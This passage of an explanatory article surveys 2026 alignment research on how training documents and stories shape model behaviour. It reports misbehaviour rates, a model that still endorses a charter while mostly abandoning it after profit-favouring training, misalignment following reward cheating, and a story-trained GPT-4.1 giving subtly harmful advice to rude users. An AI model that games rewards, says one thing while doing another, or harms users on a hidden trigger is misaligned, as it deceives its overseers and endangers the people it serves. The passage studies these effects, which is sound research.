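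Training without fiction also worked. Training on only about three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma cut misbehaviour on a set of three such tests from 22% to around 1%. The two kinds of training started from different rates on different tests, so the results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a model can learn good behaviour without stories.

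Studies differ on how long such lessons last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers at an imaginary shipping business who put a charter of principles above profit. The model then followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed just 2% of the later training examples to favour profit, compliance fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's later training encouraged good behaviour and those few shipping examples rewarded the opposite. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on documents doesn't protect a model from the wider misalignment that can follow when it learns to cheat for rewards.

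None of these experiments compared a model trained on stories about conscious, resentful machines with one trained on stories about machines that calmly pursue a goal without awakening. The AIs in the helpful stories from Anthropic's experiment had inner monologues, emotions and healthy ways of handling criticism. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this helped, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

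*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories that had only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant than from dismissive ones. If that also holds for fictional machines, HAL, who is courteous and useful for much of *2001*, could be a worse influence than a paperclip maximizer with no personality.
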